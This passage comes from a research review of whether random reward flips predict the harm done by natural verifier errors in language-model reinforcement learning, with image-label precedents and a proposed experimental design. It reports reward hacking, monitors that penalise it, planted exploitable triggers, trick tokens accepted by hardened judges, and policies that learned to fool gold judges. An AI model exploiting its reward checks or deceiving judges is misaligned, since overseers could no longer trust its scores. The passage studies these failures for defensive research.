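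This difference in structure also helps explain why Plesner and colleagues concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi point out that Plesner and colleagues tested random flips, whereas Zhu and Kang tested wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. Zhu and Kang similarly object that Lv and colleagues' random flips don't represent ordinary practice, in which a checker gives the same verdict every time.

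### Real and random errors at similar accuracy

The Llama-based reward model did less harm than random flips at similar rates, but in other comparisons random errors did less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or lower made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or higher improved it. Random errors in 19% of verdicts would leave J at about 0.6, high enough for a policy to improve. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used monitors to penalise reward hacking during training. Simulated monitors with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, matched or beat learned monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

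### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some persistent natural errors do not damage a policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, one from the original tests and one from the extended tests. Both versions used the same seeds and settings. The study fixed its main comparisons in advance and ran each version five times.

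These are the leaky tests mentioned earlier, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points. The accuracy change was measured on 292 tasks, scored with the extended tests after 400 steps, and its 90% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.74. The study's preset limit for a harmless difference was 1.5 points, so the original tests met its criterion.

That margin is large compared with what the policy learned. Training with either reward raised accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark, HumanEval+. A loss of 0.74 points would be about a third of the average gain. The result rules out a large loss of ability, but not the loss of a sizeable share of this small gain.

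The study examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests and confirmed only 48% as wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Under its first set of rules, the share was 69%, but it fell as reviewers found more faults in the extended tests. The study therefore compared a reward that accepted some wrong programs with one that rejected some correct ones.

The type of error also helps explain the mild result. A leaky test suite still accepts right programs, so J stays positive or, at worst, falls to zero, whereas a wrong answer key makes the checker reject right answers, so J is negative on that question. When a right and a wrong program both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't push the policy to replace one with the other. All the positive advantage goes to wrong programs only when every accepted program is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with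 at least one accepted program.

The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent errors, accepted programs from untrained models gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as those from trained models. On the task that contributed most of these errors, the 55 programs that reviewers confirmed as wrong were all different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit.

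An audit before training also worked well here. For each task, the study sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extended ones. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests on tasks the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The audit remained useful because the original tests' errors, unlike the keyword checker's, changed little as the policy trained.

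There is weak evidence that training with the original tests hurt performance on particular tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, the policy trained with the original tests did 1.60 points worse. However, five tasks account for 60% of that gap, and the pattern did not clearly repeat in two other model families.

In this case, an experiment with random flips would also have predicted a small loss, which is roughly right. But the study covers only short programming tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger policy, or one that trains for much longer, might find weaknesses in the tests that these models missed.

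## How to test whether one testbed predicts the other

Random flips would have given roughly the right forecast in the leaky-test experiment but favoured the wrong method on HalfCheetah. Such cases are hard to combine because one test can predict another in three different senses.

### Direction, ranking and size

The weakest claim is that a method that beats uncorrected training under random flips also beats it, by any margin, under natural errors. Testing this for one method requires training with and without it under each kind of error, with enough repeated runs to establish which does better. El Mansouri and colleagues' correction met this standard with Dr. GRPO.

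Someone choosing between methods needs a stronger claim, that both tests rank the methods in the same order. Checking this requires training several methods under both kinds of error, with the same model, task and budget.

The most demanding claim is that the size of a gain carries over, so that a gain of five points under random flips predicts a gain of about five points, or some known fraction of five, under natural errors. Testing this requires matched error rates and precise scores. El Mansouri and colleagues' correction fails this test. With Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, it gained 15.5 points under random flips but 4.5 under a reward model with similar error rates.

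Suppose method A gains 6 points under flips and 1 point under a learned reward, while method B gains 2 points under flips and 3 under the learned reward. The flip results correctly predict that both methods help, but not which one helps more or by how much.

The two testbeds can also agree on direction even when random flips have no predictive value. If nearly every method helps under natural errors, a researcher who always guesses "it helps" will usually be right without running any test. Random flips are informative only if predictions based on them are right more often than this guess.

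### Artificial and natural changes to images

Researchers on image classifiers faced a similar question years earlier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 213 conditions. Some conditions altered the test images, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Others used unaltered images from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating the original process.

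Accurate classifiers tend to do well everywhere, which makes any two tests look related. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher, although it loses far more. They therefore measure effective robustness:

$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}})$$

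Here $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from an ordinary classifier with the same original accuracy.

By this measure, robustness to artificial corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to fool the classifier, the correlation was −0.05. A few single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors. But models trained on images with altered brightness were not much more robust on the new datasets, so a test can correlate with the goal without being useful to train for.

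Other researchers soon found counterexamples. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that training on artificially altered images improved accuracy on real blurred photographs and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Taori and colleagues checked the ImageNet-R result and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the best combination of these techniques. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) adds that the time, camera and location often change at once in natural data, which makes it hard to tell why a technique failed to carry over.

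A more recent reply, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to artificial tests. It studied models that label every pixel of a street scene. Average scores under 15 artificial corruptions correlated at 0.759 with scores on real images taken at night or in bad weather. For individual types, the correlation was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

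These correlations are between raw scores, so they may arise partly because better models do better in all conditions. Taori and colleagues removed that effect, so the two results don't contradict each other. For training methods, the equivalent step is to subtract each method's gain when the reward is correct.

### Human mistakes in image labels

Those studies changed the images at test time. Wrong rewards act during training, so *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) is a closer precedent. They paid 747 online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes), with three workers per image. They also collected one new label for each training image of CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

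For comparison, they made synthetic labels that confuse the same classes equally often. If workers labeled a quarter of the trucks as cars, the synthetic set also had a quarter of the trucks labeled as cars, but those trucks were picked at random. A statistical test confirmed that the workers' mistakes were concentrated on particular kinds of image within a class. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, standard training reached 86.7% accuracy with the synthetic labels and 77.7% with the human ones.

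Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on both kinds of label, using the standard method and 17 noise-tolerant ones. Their published averages are enough to check direction and ranking. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the 18 methods rank in the same order on both kinds of label, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Human labels | Wrong labels | Same direction relative to standard training | Rank correlation |
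|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one worker's label | 17.2% | 10 of 17 methods | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker made a mistake | 40.2% | 6 of 17 methods | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker's label | 40.2% | 16 of 17 methods | 0.92 |

The methods' ranking on synthetic labels predicted almost none of their ranking on human labels for CIFAR-10, but nearly all of it for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, 16 of the 17 methods beat standard training on human labels. Always guessing that a method helps would therefore have been right 16 times, while the synthetic test was right 6 times.

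Two methods for learning from wrong labels resemble remedies for wrong rewards. Forward correction uses a confusion matrix to adjust the loss, much as Wang and colleagues' surrogate adjusts the reward. Co-teaching has two networks pick training examples for each other, like Zhang and colleagues' filter for preference labels. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, forward correction beat co-teaching by 1.1 points when the errors were synthetic but trailed it by 4.0 when they were human.

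Chance explains some of the disagreement, because eight of the 18 methods scored within half a point of one another on those synthetic labels. The same two methods came first and second in every comparison, so a researcher who wanted only the best method would have chosen correctly each time. Both use two networks and extra data augmentation.

The two datasets may differ because their labeling mistakes differ. On CIFAR-100, the test detected errors that depended on the image in only about half of the classes, which would make the human labels more like the synthetic ones. But each CIFAR-100 class has a tenth as many images as a CIFAR-10 class, so the test could have missed this dependence in the other classes.

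The analogy with reward errors is closest for preference labels, where a reward model learns from a fixed set of judgements. It no longer holds once a policy starts training. A classifier can memorise its labeller's mistakes, but it can't search for more of them because its training images are fixed. A policy generates its own outputs, and when an error raises an output's reward, the policy learns to produce more like it. Researchers can therefore copy the design of the image studies, but the correlations in those studies are weak evidence of how well random flips predict reward hacking.

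### Why five methods can't settle it

Here is an invented example. A researcher tests methods A to E under random flips, and they finish in that order, ranked 1 to 5. Under a learned reward, A to E rank 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. If $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, Spearman's rank correlation, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) gives as one of several measures of agreement, is

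$$1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(4+1+4+4+1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.3$$

Six of the ten pairs of methods come in the same order in both tests, compared with an average of five by chance. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, and 41 of those give a rank correlation of 0.3 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree at least this well about a third of the time.

The correlation would have to be at least 0.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the two rankings could differ by at most one swap of neighbouring methods. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.3 from zero would take around 45 methods. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which compares rankings of AI agents, therefore treats intervals based on six or seven models as exploratory.

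Variation between runs also limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose two methods truly differ by 0.5 points, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs each, the better method comes out ahead about 70% of the time, so two repetitions of the same test agree on which method is better only 58% of the time. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data tables that contain text, proves more generally that as two benchmarks of equal size grow, the pair of models that is hardest to separate determines how fast their rankings converge.

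*BenchBrowser* (2026) ranks models on two random samples of one benchmark and uses the agreement between the rankings as a ceiling. A researcher can do the same for training methods by repeating the learned-reward runs with new seeds and measuring how well the new ranking correlates with the original. A correlation of 0.3 between the learned-reward and random-flip rankings is fairly good if the ceiling is 0.5, but poor if it is 0.95.

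### What larger comparisons cost

Several studies have run the full training process to answer a related question, whether a reward model's accuracy on fixed outputs predicts the quality of the policy it produces. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one policy with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes from users who compared the policies' answers. Their own accuracy measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

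Frick and colleagues stopped at nine policies because of the cost, which is still a small sample. The four lowest-ranked policies finished within 4 points of one another, with margins of error of about 10 points, so their order is unknown. The study also compared many measures on the same nine policies, which tends to make the best measure look better than it is. Training used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so it could not search for new answers that exploit the reward models' flaws.

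*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment of 156 runs, with three runs for each combination of 13 reward models and four language models. Rank correlations between accuracy and improvement in the gold score stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. In *R-Align* (2026), two judge models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, but of the policies trained with each, one kept improving and the other collapsed.

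Shang and colleagues also report regret, the share of the best possible gain that is lost by choosing a worse reward model. If the best reward model would have raised the gold score by 0.20 and the chosen one raises it by 0.15, the regret is 25%. Regret suits a researcher who will use only one method. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons, choosing a method by its results on synthetic labels would have led to no regret, even though the rank correlation was close to zero.

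### What the survey of 58 studies found

No one has compared training methods under random and natural reward errors at this scale. Gupta and Joshi come closest to providing an overview. They searched by keyword for work published up to September 2026, followed the references of four starting papers, and kept 58 studies that measure, analyse, exploit or reduce errors in an automatic reward. For each study, they recorded the verifier, the origin, direction and structure of its errors, the training set-up and the effect on training.

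They conclude that the structure of an error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that the error rate determines how much is lost in each case. A verifier's accuracy on fixed outputs only roughly predicts the result of training, partly because its errors can change as the policy changes. When a model grades itself, its prior knowledge limits how much it can gain, but a small amount of outside checking recovers most of the loss.

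Almost every remedy has been tested against only one kind of error. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The survey therefore can't establish whether a ranking of remedies under one kind of error holds under another. And because 44 of the 46 training studies use a Qwen model, a ranking found in them might not hold for other models.

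Combining the studies statistically wouldn't fill the gap. They differ in models, training budgets and reference scores, so Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction and type of outcome, not the size of effects. To make future results comparable, they propose a reporting protocol:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings, including how it extracts answers; separately, the grader used for evaluation |
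| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates (or J, with its margin of error), measured both early and late in training on what the policy itself writes; the structure of the errors; results of trick answers for model-based verifiers |
| Training | A trusted reward next to the training reward; the final and best checkpoints; success with one try and with several; variation between seeds |
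| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines with random and format-only rewards; tests newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | The accuracy of the rewards, not only of the guessed answers |
| Data | Audited answer keys; training examples from other models filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

The line on missing answer keys matters because the accuracy of the keys can differ greatly from the accuracy of the rewards. In one study that used the policy's most common answer as the key, only 37% of the keys were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key, so most of them still correctly received no reward.

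Measuring error rates at the start and end of training would distinguish the keyword checker from the coin-flip checker, which an initial audit can't do. But finding out whether one testbed predicts the other requires testing the same method under two kinds of error, and the protocol doesn't include that.

### Four rewards for the same methods

A direct test would train every method and the uncorrected algorithm under each of four rewards, with the same model, task and budget. The rewards would be a correct reward, one with random flips, one with a planted trigger, and a natural reward with a hidden reference.

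Training on the correct reward as well can show whether a method improves training in general rather than tolerance of errors. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 60% to 64% under flips and from 70% to 73% under the correct reward. Three of the four points gained under flips may have nothing to do with tolerating errors. Accuracy under the correct reward isn't always an upper limit, however. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs that it produces often, and that wrongly giving those outputs a low reward can speed up learning. So if a policy trained on a faulty reward beats one trained on the correct reward, the experiment doesn't necessarily contain a mistake.

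The random flips should have the same false positive and false negative rates as the natural reward, measured on outputs that the policy actually writes. If the natural reward then does more harm, its initial error rates can't explain the difference, but the rates may have risen during training. To check this, the researcher can record the natural reward's error rates at intervals and rerun the flips with the same changing rates. If the natural reward still does more harm, the remaining difference must come from which outputs the errors affect or how they cluster. A method that does badly under flips shouldn't be excluded from the later tests, because methods such as SignCert-PO rely on patterns that random flips lack.

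A planted trigger can show that a method does not resist exploitable errors, while the researcher still knows every correct verdict. The test is informative only if a policy trained without the method learns to exploit the trigger. In the CHERRL testbed, policies never exploited two of the eight planted biases, so any method would have appeared to resist those two.

The triggers should also be new to the method's developers. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge fine-tuned on known trick tokens. The fine-tuning reduced the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42, but a new search found tokens that judges hardened this way accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

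The trusted score has to measure the task that the policy trained on, because a general benchmark can miss damage to that task. In CHERRL, the self-praise bias did the most damage to instruction following, but Wang and colleagues report that the policy trained with that bias scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, than the policy from clean training (10.5 compared with 8.5).

The natural reward tests the claim that matters in practice. If a method passes the three artificial tests but fails this one, passing the artificial tests is not enough to show that it is robust in practice. A failure on this test is also the hardest to explain, because natural errors differ from random ones in several ways at once. The hidden reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to fool the gold judge as well as the training judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing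 benchmark. If the natural reward is a judge, it is sensible to check a sample of outputs by hand.

Before starting the natural runs, the researcher should write down the ranking that the flips predict and the ranking that the triggers predict. The results then show which artificial test better predicts the natural ranking, and how close each comes to the ceiling set by repeating the natural runs.

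Existing studies cover parts of this sequence. Plesner and colleagues compared a correct reward, random flips and real judges, but did not plant a trigger or compare remedies. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* covers random labels, a format-only reward, the model's own wrong answers and real annotation mistakes, but it tests the full set of five remedies only on the model's own wrong answers.

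Running the whole sequence with five methods plus uncorrected training, four rewards, three model families and five runs of each combination would take 360 training runs. Even then, the result would cover only one natural reward, and five methods are too few to establish a ranking. Comparing one method with uncorrected training would take 120 runs and could answer the question of direction for that method. The 240 runs saved would be enough to test that method on four more natural rewards, each with its own matched flips.
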